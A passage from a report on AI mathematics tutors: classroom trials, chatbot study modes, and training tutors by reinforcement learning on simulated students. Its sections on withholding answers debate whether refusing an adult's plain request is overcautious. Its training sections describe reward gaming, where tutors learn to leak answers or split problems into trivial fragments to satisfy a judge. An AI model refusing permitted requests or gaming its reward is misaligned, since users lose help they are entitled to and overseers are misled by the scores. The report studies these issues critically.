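| Rule only | 9.8 | 15.7 | 58% | 37% |
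| AI and rule | 6.9 | 16.9 | 57% | 39% |

The rule nearly doubled the share of students who got three problems in a row right, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Three correct answers in a row are therefore weak evidence that a student has learned a method. Some students may have been lucky or repeated a pattern they soon forgot. The rule also kept students on the first exercise longer, and only 56% of them started the second, compared with 78% of students without the rule.

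### A small gain a week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues rely most on the test question that matched the first exercise, because nearly all students had reached that exercise. Among students under the rule, 40.2% of those with AI answered it correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. This gain of about three points was marginally significant, meaning that if the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, so the students with AI were probably not just better at mathematics.

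Three points is a small gain, but the benefit of practice itself was also small. Among students with neither AI nor the rule, those who had practised the first exercise's topic scored only about four points higher on its test question than those who hadn't. A tutor that added three points in one lesson could be worthwhile if the gain built up over a year, but one lesson isn't enough to tell whether it would.

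The four-group table gives reason for more caution. Students with both AI and the rule scored no higher on the practised topic than students with neither. The AI gain appears only when they are compared with students who had the rule but no tutor. The rule may make students persist and the tutor may make their persistence useful, as the researchers had predicted. Alternatively, the rule may have slightly harmed learning by taking up lesson time, and the tutor may have offset that harm. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain much of the pattern.

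The researchers found an AI gain of 5.9 points on topics they classed as more difficult and none on easier ones. They take this as a sign that the tutor helped students reason through problems. But a week later, students without AI scored higher on the "difficult" topics than on the "easier" ones (44% against 30%), so difficulty may not explain the result.

There was also no sign that the tutor helped weaker students more. Its estimated benefit was half a point for students with below-average earlier mathematics scores and three points for those with above-average scores, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

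### Waiting or stepping in

The two experiments are good evidence that a tutor should not rely on students to ask for help. Khanmigo was free, students had time set aside to use it, and they could ask with one click, yet the median student did not contact it in five out of six sessions in which they made a mistake. NUMI's walkthroughs began without a request, and students who got them recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

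The case that proactive help improves learning is much weaker, and the NUMI experiment did not really test it. Students without AI also got help they had not asked for, because the written solution appeared automatically after a mistake. The experiment therefore compared conversation to written explanation, much as the physics experiments with AutoTutor did. It had no group in which the same tutor waited for students to ask for help.

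Comparing NUMI with Khanmigo doesn't fill that gap, because too much else differed. Khanmigo's students were behind in mathematics and used it for up to two years. A whole range of students used NUMI, in a single lesson with a new program, a script for the teacher and a test the students knew was coming. In Turkey, students using GPT Tutor, which waited for them to write, did no better on an exam than students using a textbook, but GPT Tutor differed from NUMI in even more ways.

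It is also unclear which part of the walkthrough helped. NUMI guessed at the misconception behind each wrong answer, but the researchers did not report how often it guessed correctly. Students might have recovered just as well with a tutor that skipped the guess and asked the same questions about each step. The students also spent longer on each mistake, and some of the benefit may have come from slowing down.

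A more direct experiment would give four groups of students the same problems. The tutor would wait for students in the first group to press the button, and the same tutor would start after a mistake in the second. The third group would get the tutor's questions at each step without its guess at the misconception, and the fourth would get only the written solution. Students should be tested at least a week later, and the experiment should include enough weaker students to show whether the tutor helps those who would never have pressed the button.

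## Study modes in general chatbots and who decides to withhold

Khanmigo and NUMI worked inside lessons, so the software already had the exercise and could treat every user as a student. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude start with an empty text box. The user may be a pupil, a parent checking homework or a shop manager who needs a figure quickly, and by default all of them get an answer. In 2025 the three companies each added a mode that guides the user towards the answer. Someone has to switch that mode on, so someone has to decide whether the chatbot should withhold an answer. The question of who should make that decision mostly didn't come up in the school trials.

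### What the three modes do

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced learning mode for universities in April 2025. ChatGPT's study mode followed in July and Gemini's Guided Learning in August. The table uses the companies' own descriptions, including OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* and Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. For Claude, it also uses the instructions that the software writes for a calculus course, from Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025).

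| | ChatGPT study mode | Gemini Guided Learning | Claude learning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to switch it on | Type @study, or choose Study from a menu | Click Guided Learning below the text box | Set up a learning project for a course |
| What it asks first | What you know, where you got stuck, or what step you would try | Open-ended questions about the topic | "How would you approach this problem?" |
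| When it gives the answer | Usually after guidance, sometimes directly | Guides the user to a homework answer instead of supplying it | Does not solve homework directly, but makes flashcards and summaries on request |
| What it does with a vague request | Asks questions to gauge the user's level | Asks the user to clarify | Asks briefly whether to tutor or to help directly |

A ChatGPT user leaves study mode by deleting the Study label from the message box. It is less clear how Claude's learning mode is currently offered. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported in August 2025 that every user could pick "Learning" from a menu of writing styles and turn it off at any time. Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* does not include it among the four preset styles, but Anthropic's *Navigating AI in higher education together* still describes learning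 mode as available to universities.

The study modes rely largely on written instructions to a general model. OpenAI says in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, accepted that they would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes", and planned to train the behaviour into its models later. Google had already trained its LearnLM models for teaching, and Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that better prompting alone had not been enough. Google still added instructions, and Meares (2025) mentions two of them in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, one on clarifying vague requests and one on homework.

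For a struggling student, the Claude instructions recommend breaking the problem into simpler parts, using analogies and trying a different explanation, but they set no point at which a student who is still stuck should see the solution. NUMI's instructions did set a limit, with the tutor explaining a step after three wrong answers on it.

All three modes also work better for people who can describe what they need. OpenAI advises users to state their level, the exact topic, their goal and what they already understand, and to ask for a slower pace if they need one. The reviewer in Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* did this and got better results, but noted that only an experienced learner would think to do it. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* found that Guided Learning did well with a specific problem but could drift when the opening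 request was as broad as "Can you teach me about the Schrödinger equation?" These are single reviewers' impressions, but they fit what Miyake and Norman found with novices, who are the least able to write the message OpenAI recommends.

### OpenAI's trial with college students

OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, and published early results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). One group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries disabled. The other two groups used variants of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways, and swapped variants between subjects. The study session before each exam nominally lasted 40 minutes. The analysis included everyone offered study mode, however little they used it.

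In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. This is a relative difference, so if the group without AI had averaged 60 marks, the study mode groups would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and some students lost study time to technical problems. OpenAI gives no margin of error for either result, so readers can't tell how precise the 15% is or whether the effect of study mode really differed between the two subjects.

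No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study lacks the comparison that Bastani and colleagues made in Turkey between guarded and unguarded versions of the same model. Study mode might have beaten web search because it asked questions and held answers back, or because any chatbot explains microeconomics faster than a series of videos. OpenAI has since turned to tools for measuring learning over longer periods.

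Fischer, Rau and Rilke's experiment on learning economics, with 334 university students, comes closer to isolating the effect of withholding. One group had only a textbook chapter, a second could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for a while. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those with restricted access, the opposite of what one would expect if early help stopped adults from thinking. The restriction concerned when students could use the tutor, not whether it gave answers, so the result is evidence against a forced delay but provides little evidence about hints. The experiment also covered only one short study session.

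### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google's trial was larger and ran in schools. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

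The teacher introduced the aims at the start of each lesson. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer, and the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Teachers also wrote starter prompts so that students did not face an empty text box with nothing to ask.

An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost half an SD. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of planned experiments, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel. The interval is wide despite that many students because the researchers randomised only 48 classes, and classes differ for many reasons.

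Google translates the gain from eight weeks into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is so large because students there usually advance very little in a year. The same gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Direct solutions made up 2.1% of Gemini's messages and guiding questions 76.4%. Students seemed to adapt to this. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Students may have become more interested in the method or just found that asking for the answer didn't work.

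The trial can't show that withholding answers caused the gain, because the treated classes also received devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this and describes the teachers' role as essential. A trial of the same lessons with an ordinary chatbot would show what the guiding questions added.

Stronger students gained more, with the estimated effect rising by 0.195 SD for each SD a student was ahead at the start. That implies a gain of about 0.06 SD (0.258 − 0.195) for a student who started one SD below average and 0.45 SD for one who started one SD above. The research team suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers are barriers for weaker students. A tutor that replies mostly in questions may be another barrier, since a student has to know something to answer them.

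### The Maryland trial and the dispute over it

The result that drew the most attention in autumn 2026 was negative. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant that the University of Maryland had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and that used materials selected by each instructor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost wanted a test before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, and that 15 of 30 instructors were chosen at random to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates.

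Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. The gap was 0.29 SD, and only marginally significant, when the comparison also included courses matched only with similar ones. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

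Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are too large to believe, because hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students who had access opened it even once, and about 40% of those had a single session. A rough calculation shows the force of this objection. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of students did, then the average loss among users would have to be:

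0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which no plausible chatbot does in one or two sessions.

So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else separated the two groups. The first is possible because an official chatbot might signal that AI is acceptable and lead students to use ChatGPT. Liu, Sweet and colleagues point to the wider AI environment when they interpret their results. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could affect the results a good deal. The participation figure also depends partly on the instructors, since a course with fewer online quizzes will record less participation from equally diligent students.

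The trial is also poor evidence about withholding, whichever explanation is right. The tool answered directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students, but only two ended the term in that mode. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. Headlines about an "AI tutor" lowering grades are therefore about a tool that few students used and that mostly answered questions.

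In the trial, the university let instructors decide whether to withhold answers, and nearly all of them ended up with the default, which was to give a plain answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leave the decision to the user, and their default is also a plain answer. Students who avoid asking for help are unlikely to look for a menu item that makes help harder to get.

### When an adult asks for the answer

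Suppose an adult pastes in the exercise "A jacket costs £48 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and adds, "Just tell me the answer." The answer is £60, because £48 is 80% of the original price and 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60.

One argument for telling the person the answer is that the chatbot doesn't know why they are asking. They may have already worked out £60 and want to check it, or they may be pricing stock and have no wish to learn percentages. Adults are entitled to decide which skills are worth their time. Refusing also does little to protect their learning, because another chatbot will answer within seconds. There is little evidence that withholding helps adults. Unrestricted access gave the best results in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, and undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with a chatbot that wasn't instructed to withhold anything.

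But people judge their own learning badly. Students in Turkey who used the open chatbot learned less and did not notice. In the online experiments with GPT-5, adults who mostly wanted answers later solved fewer problems alone than those who had asked for hints. A person who switches on study mode has asked for guidance, but an hour later may be tired enough to ask for answers instead. A chatbot that always follows the latest message gives the earlier choice no weight. OpenAI describes study mode as a way to "learn something—not just finish something", so a user who selected it can fairly expect some resistance.

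Both sides can agree on most cases. Outside a study mode, a chatbot should give a direct answer to an adult who plainly asks for one. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and it distinguishes someone who only wants working code from someone who wants to learn to write it. Inside a study mode, the chatbot can reasonably respond to a first request for the answer with a hint and a reminder that the full solution is available.

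They differ on the second request. The Claude instructions for the calculus course bar the model from solving homework directly, with no exception for an adult who insists. That seems too strict for a mode the user chose. A ChatGPT user can delete the Study label and get the answer at once, so a tutor that keeps refusing irritates the student for a few seconds and then loses them. If the tutor shows the solution within study mode, it can follow with a second problem, such as finding the original price of a coat that costs £63 after a 30% discount. The geometry students who learned most from bottom-out hints were those who stopped to think about them, and a second problem gives the adult a reason to think about the solution.

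### A child whose teacher set the rules

In a thirteen-year-old's mathematics lesson, the teacher chooses the tutor and the topic, and knows things that the child may not, such as that Friday's test covers reversed percentages. The argument from self-direction that applies to adults has much less force here, and a child's "just tell me" should not override the teacher's setting. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, reflected this view in 2024. In one example, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints instead of the whole answer, and the tutor continues to do so when a student orders it to ignore its instructions.

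ChatGPT now lets administrators of some university and school workspaces require study mode, in which case the selector disappears. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can schedule "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Neither control applies to custom versions of ChatGPT or to saved projects, and Study hours don't affect conversations that are already open. With Gemini, a teacher can post a direct link to Guided Learning in Google Classroom, but the link doesn't require students to use it.

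A teacher who has the authority to withhold answers is also responsible for the child who stays stuck. In Sierra Leone, the teacher was in the room and ended each lesson with a discussion, so a pair who made no progress with Gemini still heard an explanation. In the UK trial of LearnLM, teachers cut the questioning short when students became frustrated. GPT Tutor in Turkey had no such fallback, and its students might finish a session without seeing a full solution. A teacher who tells a tutor never to give the answer should also tell it what to do after several failed attempts. It could work through the £63 coat problem in full and leave the jacket problem to the child, or alert the teacher.

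### Only the word "help"

Suppose someone writes only "help" above the jacket exercise. Neither view of authority settles what the chatbot should do. It can't defer to a plain request, because "help" could mean "give me the answer" or "teach me this". It also can't appeal to the learning the person came for, because nothing shows that they came to learn.

An ordinary chatbot will probably explain the whole solution. This suits the parent and the shop manager, and it may suit a beginner who has never seen the method. It most harms a student who could have found the next step alone. A study mode may instead ask where the user got stuck, but someone who can write only "help" probably can't answer that.

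A better question is "Would you like to see the solution, or work it out together?" The learner can answer in one word, and the answer settles what they want from the conversation, which is what the two views disagree about. The Claude instructions come close to this by calling for a brief question about whether to tutor or assist. An adult's answer should normally decide the matter. If they choose the solution, the tutor should give it without further testing their motives, and shouldn't ask again for every exercise they paste in.

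The reply doesn't reveal what confuses them. If the person chooses to work it out, the next question has to be whether the shop took 20% off the jacket's original price or off the £48. Someone who picks £48 will probably add 20% of it and get £57.60. The tutor can then ask them to take 20% off £57.60, which gives £46.08, not £48, so they can see that adding 20% back doesn't undo the discount. If the reply is "idk", a worked solution followed by the £63 coat problem would be more useful than another question.

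The tutor also can't tell from the choice whether the user is thirteen and meant to be doing the exercise unaided. In a class, the teacher's settings should already cover this, so the tutor can go straight to the question about the jacket. In an ordinary chat at home, a child who picks "see the solution" looks the same as the shop manager. A parent's schedule could start that chat in study mode, but only if someone set it up before the child typed "help".

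## Training a tutor by reinforcement learning on simulated students

OpenAI built study mode out of written instructions and planned to train the behaviour into its models later. Such training has to counteract the usual methods, which teach a chatbot to answer at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this model scores highly. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes the standard version as a way of aligning single replies. Judged on its own, a full solution to 1/2 + 1/3 will usually look more helpful than a question about whether the sum is more than a half, because the question helps only several messages later, after the rating has been made.

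Developers also train models by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. *ICPO* (2026) reports that models trained this way tend to answer unclear requests overconfidently instead of asking what the user means. In the same simulated mathematics conversations, models did better when their first attempt at an answer came later.

### What instructions can and cannot change

Instructing a model to withhold the answer doesn't always work. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had several general models act as tutors under instructions never to reveal the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o still revealed the solution in 35% of conversations, and the large open model Qwen2.5-72B did so in 61%. A less capable version of Qwen, a tenth of that size, revealed it in only 29%.

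Prompts can also change how a model asks questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compared prompts for clarifying unclear requests and found that some made models more efficient, while others made them better at working out what the user wanted. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a stronger measure stopped models from answering until they had asked a minimum number of questions. This raised the share of cases in which two Qwen models gathered enough information by 10 and 26 percentage points, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-mini or an open OpenAI model. Evidently, some models can ask useful questions but stop too soon, while others need more than a ban on early answers.

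### A reward for the whole conversation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues wanted to change the habit itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They scored whole conversations instead of single replies, and language models played every part:

1. A tutor model and a student model discuss a mathematics problem for up to 16 messages. In about half the conversations the student opens with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor starts.
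2. The student model reads the conversation and writes eight complete solutions. The share that is correct is the solve rate.
3. A judge model reads the conversation twice for leaked answers and twice for style. The pedagogy score is 1 if it accepts the conversation all four times, and 0 otherwise.

The reward combines the two scores:

solve rate = correct solutions ÷ 8

reward = solve rate + λ × (pedagogy − 1)

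The designer chooses λ, the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects. Suppose that one conversation leaks the answer and scores 0.9 for solving and 0 for pedagogy, while another guides the student and scores 0.6 and 1:

leaking: 0.9 + λ × (0 − 1) = 0.9 − λ

guiding: 0.6 + λ × (1 − 1) = 0.6

The guiding conversation scores higher only if λ is greater than 0.3. λ is the largest drop in solve rate that the designer will accept to avoid a rejected conversation. A solve rate can't exceed 1, so when λ is above 1, an accepted conversation always scores higher than a rejected one, apart from small adjustments for format and length.

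For each problem, the tutor has eight conversations, and training compares each one's reward with the group average. If half of them leak and half guide, as in the example, then with a λ of 0.5 the leaking conversations get a reward of 0.4 and the guiding ones 0.6. The average is 0.5, so training makes the tutor's wording in the guiding conversations more likely. With a λ of 0.2, the leaking conversations get 0.7 and the guiding ones still get 0.6, so training teaches the tutor to leak.

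The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B. Training used 10,000 problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time, and each run cost about $400. The table gives results on 500 other problems, judged by a model from a different family. The last column shows how a separate model, trained to recognize good teaching, scored the tutor's messages, with higher scores being better.

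| Tutor | Rise in solve rate after the conversation | Conversations that leaked the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11 points | 29% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36 points | 90% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 31 points | 25% | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25 points | 11% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 25 points | 18% | 3.2 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29 points | 15% | 3.6 |
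| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21 points | 5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33 points | 35% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39 points | 47% | −1.5 |
| SocraticLM, an open tutoring model | 16 points | 40% | 1.7 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4 points | 1% | 6.8 |

A larger λ generally meant fewer leaks and a smaller rise in the solve rate. The trend is not smooth, but with one figure per setting, some of the bumps may be chance differences between training runs. The model trained with λ = 0.75 beat the untrained model on every measure in the table. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of training on the same model, teaching it either to imitate accepted conversations or to prefer them to rejected ones. With either kind, it leaked in 36% of conversations, more than before training. A version rewarded only for pedagogy leaked in just 3% of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 8 points.

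The reward does not measure whether the tutor has found the student's mistake, and the tutor did not get better at finding mistakes. On a separate benchmark, its score for locating them was 0.39 out of 1 before training and 0.35 or 0.36 afterwards.

The scores can also miss mathematical errors, as one of the published conversations shows. In the problem, someone presses the square root key on a calculator instead of the x² key and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 told the student that the answer would have been 81, added that "we're not giving the answer away", and praised the student for repeating 81. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as an example of good guidance. In their bad example, DeepSeek V3 solves the same problem outright and gets 6,561. The judge's instructions cover leaks and style but not whether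 the mathematics is right. The solve rate should lower the reward for a wrong answer during training, but it can't stop the finished tutor from giving one.

### A student with adjustable knowledge

The student in that experiment was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a student. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated student that can be controlled more closely. The simulator lists the pieces of knowledge a problem requires and which of them depend on others, and records which ones the student has mastered. For 1/2 + 1/3, it might record that the student understands equivalent fractions but can't yet find a common denominator. It also gives the student five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. Before writing each message, it selects the student's next action, such as attempting a step, asking for help or going off task.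 It updates the student's knowledge as the conversation goes on.

The reward is broader too. A judge model scores the tutor on accuracy, avoiding leaks, finishing the lesson, keeping information manageable, asking guiding questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. An unfinished conversation gets nothing for any of them. A plain average of the eight scores would mostly reflect whichever varied most, so Chang and colleagues first put each on a common scale:

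relative score = (score − average for the group) ÷ SD of the group

Each group has eight conversations about one problem with the same starting student, and the final reward averages the eight relative scores. If all the conversations are about equally kind but half leak, kindness still counts as much as leaking.

The tutor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was first trained to imitate 193,000 conversations generated by another model, then trained by reinforcement learning. Its average rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 69 to 84 out of 100, and its score for avoiding leaks rose from 41 to 77. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred it to the untrained model 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to it. Those two general models were only prompted to tutor, so the case against prompting is weaker for recent models than Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues'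 results suggest.

Conversations grew to about 15 rounds during development, so Chang and colleagues added a small penalty for length. The penalty cut them to about seven rounds and slightly raised the overall score from their own judge, but the scores for guidance and adaptation fell. It could disadvantage students who need several exchanges before they write anything a tutor can use.

The simulated student also rarely got anything completely wrong. Of its messages, 66% contained a correct attempt, 25% a partly correct one, 4.5% an incorrect one and 4.5% no attempt. Misconceptions appeared in under 2%. A tutor trained with this student gets a lot of practice at encouraging someone who is nearly right, but very little at working out what false rule a student is following.

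### Predicted success and teachers' instructions

Another approach scores one tutor message at a time. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible next messages for each point in a conversation, some from human tutors and some from language models. One model predicted the chance that the student's next reply would be correct, and GPT-4o rated the message as teaching. The combined score was:

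score = λ × chance of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × teaching rating

Here a larger λ favours the student's success, the reverse of its role in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' formula. The researchers paired messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B to favour the better message in each pair.

With λ = 0.5, the average predicted chance that the student would reply correctly was 65% for the trained model, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. GPT-4o had instructions to elicit correct replies, so prompting alone was not enough to match the trained model. The trained model's teaching rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's, 9.4 out of 10.

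The gain came mainly from asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student works out that she takes in $60 per dozen but mistakes this for her profit, which is $10.

| Tutor | What the tutor did | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Pointed out that the $60 isn't all profit because she had to buy the strawberries, and told the student to try again | 33% | 4 |
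| GPT-4o | Worked out the $5 profit on half a dozen and asked for the total | 59% | 10 |
| Trained model | Asked what $50 divided by 2 is | 84% | 10 |

The human tutor named the misunderstanding most directly and got the lowest scores. The trained model's question is a sensible small step, but a student can answer $25 and still think that the money Chloe takes is her profit. A reward for the next correct reply is the same whether or not the student still has this misunderstanding. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues also asked two university students to rank the messages by how likely they were to lead to a correct reply. The trained model ranked best, but the two students barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06), so this is weak support for the model.

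Google trained LearnLM, the model in the Eedi trial, to follow instructions from teachers and developers. *LearnLM* (2024) argues that good tutoring varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures for one definition to fit. Each training conversation therefore began with a different instruction describing how the tutor should behave. Vague instructions made training worse, because the model learned to ignore them. People then rated replies by how well they followed the instruction, and the model learned from those ratings through reinforcement learning, which worked much better than imitating examples. Google mixed this material into Gemini's general training so the model would keep its other abilities.

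This lets the teacher make the decision about withholding, which the developer makes when it is set through λ. The teacher also has to say when the tutor should stop withholding. In the first table, LearnLM had almost no leaks but raised the solve rate by only 4 points, which suggests why that instruction matters.

To test the 2024 version of LearnLM, Google had educators play learners in 49 scenarios. Other experts who read the conversations preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now. In a later comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), one role-playing expert complained that a tutor "simply gave the answers". Educators can easily recognize that fault, but they are less suited to playing a student who has no idea what to ask, because they know the subject.

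### Copying, cooperation and confusion

A more serious doubt about simulated students is whether the solve rate measures understanding. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, the student model could see the conversation when it wrote its final solutions, so it could copy an answer or combine hints without understanding them. The result for λ = 0 looks like copying. The student model could solve about 25% of the problems alone, and the conversations raised this by 36 points to about 61%. The tutor model could solve 66% alone, so a student that simply repeated the tutor's answers would have done about as well.

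The judge rejects obvious leaks, but a tutor can still break a problem into fragments until only something like 2 + 3 remains. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutors with a low λ do this. Hiding the conversation and setting a different problem on the same skill would make copying much less useful. The researchers acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems, and that nobody has tried their tutor with real students.

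The student model was also unusually cooperative. It was told that there would be a test at the end and advised to work with the teacher. The judge's instructions are written for such a student as well. They include an example exchange in which a student doesn't understand the second step of a solution, the teacher asks which part is confusing, and the student replies that it is the part where the fraction is simplified. The student in this example can already locate the confusion, which is most of the diagnosis.

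Under the same instructions, the judge must reject conversations in which the teacher talks much more than the student. In real chats on Eedi, human tutors averaged 15 words a message and students averaged four, so many of those tutors would probably fail. A tutor trained under this rule could learn to say less to a quiet student who needs an explanation.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutor training, describes a problem it calls "fake confusion". The simulated student expresses a misunderstanding without lacking any knowledge, or gets over it unrealistically fast. A weak tutor can then appear successful, and the error carries over into testing if researchers use the same simulator for both training and testing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to a "competence paradox", in which developers ask a model trained to be capable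 to act as if it knew only part of a subject.

### How closely simulated students match real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured how closely simulated students match real ones, using about 1,900 Eedi chats between middle-school students and human tutors. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the real student had written. They used seven measures, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

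| What they compared | GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the student behaved | Llama-3.1-8B trained on real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of message, such as an answer, a question or "I don't know" | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Whether the answer was right or wrong | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| The particular error, when the student made one | 2% | 19% | 5% |
| Change in the student's estimated knowledge | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
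| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| How well the tutor's real next message follows | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The simple prompt was nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their student model, so the first column is directly relevant to their method, although GPT-4.1 is a different model. Students simulated by prompting asked for information too often, and didn't often enough just say that they didn't understand, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic. A tutor that practises with them will be trained to expect questions that real students seldom ask, as Khanmigo's records also suggest.

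Training on real chats helped with most of this but overcorrected. The trained model averaged about two words a message and almost never asked for information. Its messages also varied little from one simulated student to the next, whereas some real students wrote a lot and others sounded helpless throughout.

The simulated students were worst at reproducing errors. Even with a summary that included the student's mistakes, GPT-4.1 reproduced the specific error only 19% of the time. No simulator could match every message, because the same student might write something different on another day, and Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues don't know how high a perfect one would score. But a simulator that scores 2%, as one did with a simple prompt, is a poor basis for teaching a tutor to diagnose misconceptions.

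Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on Eedi chats too. Experts who saw a real and a simulated reply identified the real one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated replies are fairly convincing as single messages, but replies like "ok" or "is it 5" are easy to imitate. The test doesn't show that a simulated student applies the same false rule throughout a conversation.

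### Simulating silent, vague and mistaken students

To learn to handle silence, a tutor needs simulated students that leave messages unanswered, or reply only "ok" or "idk", about as often as real students do. The reward also must not penalize the tutor for talking more when this happens.

To simulate students who can't say what confuses them, the simulator needs to give each one a hidden reason for the confusion, such as a slip, a missing piece of knowledge or a false rule. These students should all start with the same message, such as "I don't get it", but respond differently to the tutor's next question so that the tutor can discover the reason. Because the simulator stores the reason, the reward could partly depend on whether the tutor found it.

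A simulated student who makes mistakes needs a rule that produces wrong answers. A student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators should do so on every sum until something in the conversation challenges the rule. The faulty procedures in BUGGY, a program from the 1970s, were this consistent. A language model could supply the student's words while such a procedure supplied the answers. A final problem such as 1/3 + 1/4, given to the student without the conversation, would show whether the student still used the rule.

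Training simulated students on real chats made their messages more like real ones in length and kind, but did little to make their errors more realistic. PEARL's record of mastery made the students more varied, but they still made few mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues mention a method that makes a model unlearn particular concepts and then relearn them through tutoring. This addresses the competence paradox more directly than prompting does.

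Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to imitate individual students in *StudentSim*. They trained a small model on the records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each of 60 people in chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the copies predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with a description of the player. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where the copies predicted which of four options a student chose 64% of the time, compared with 61%.

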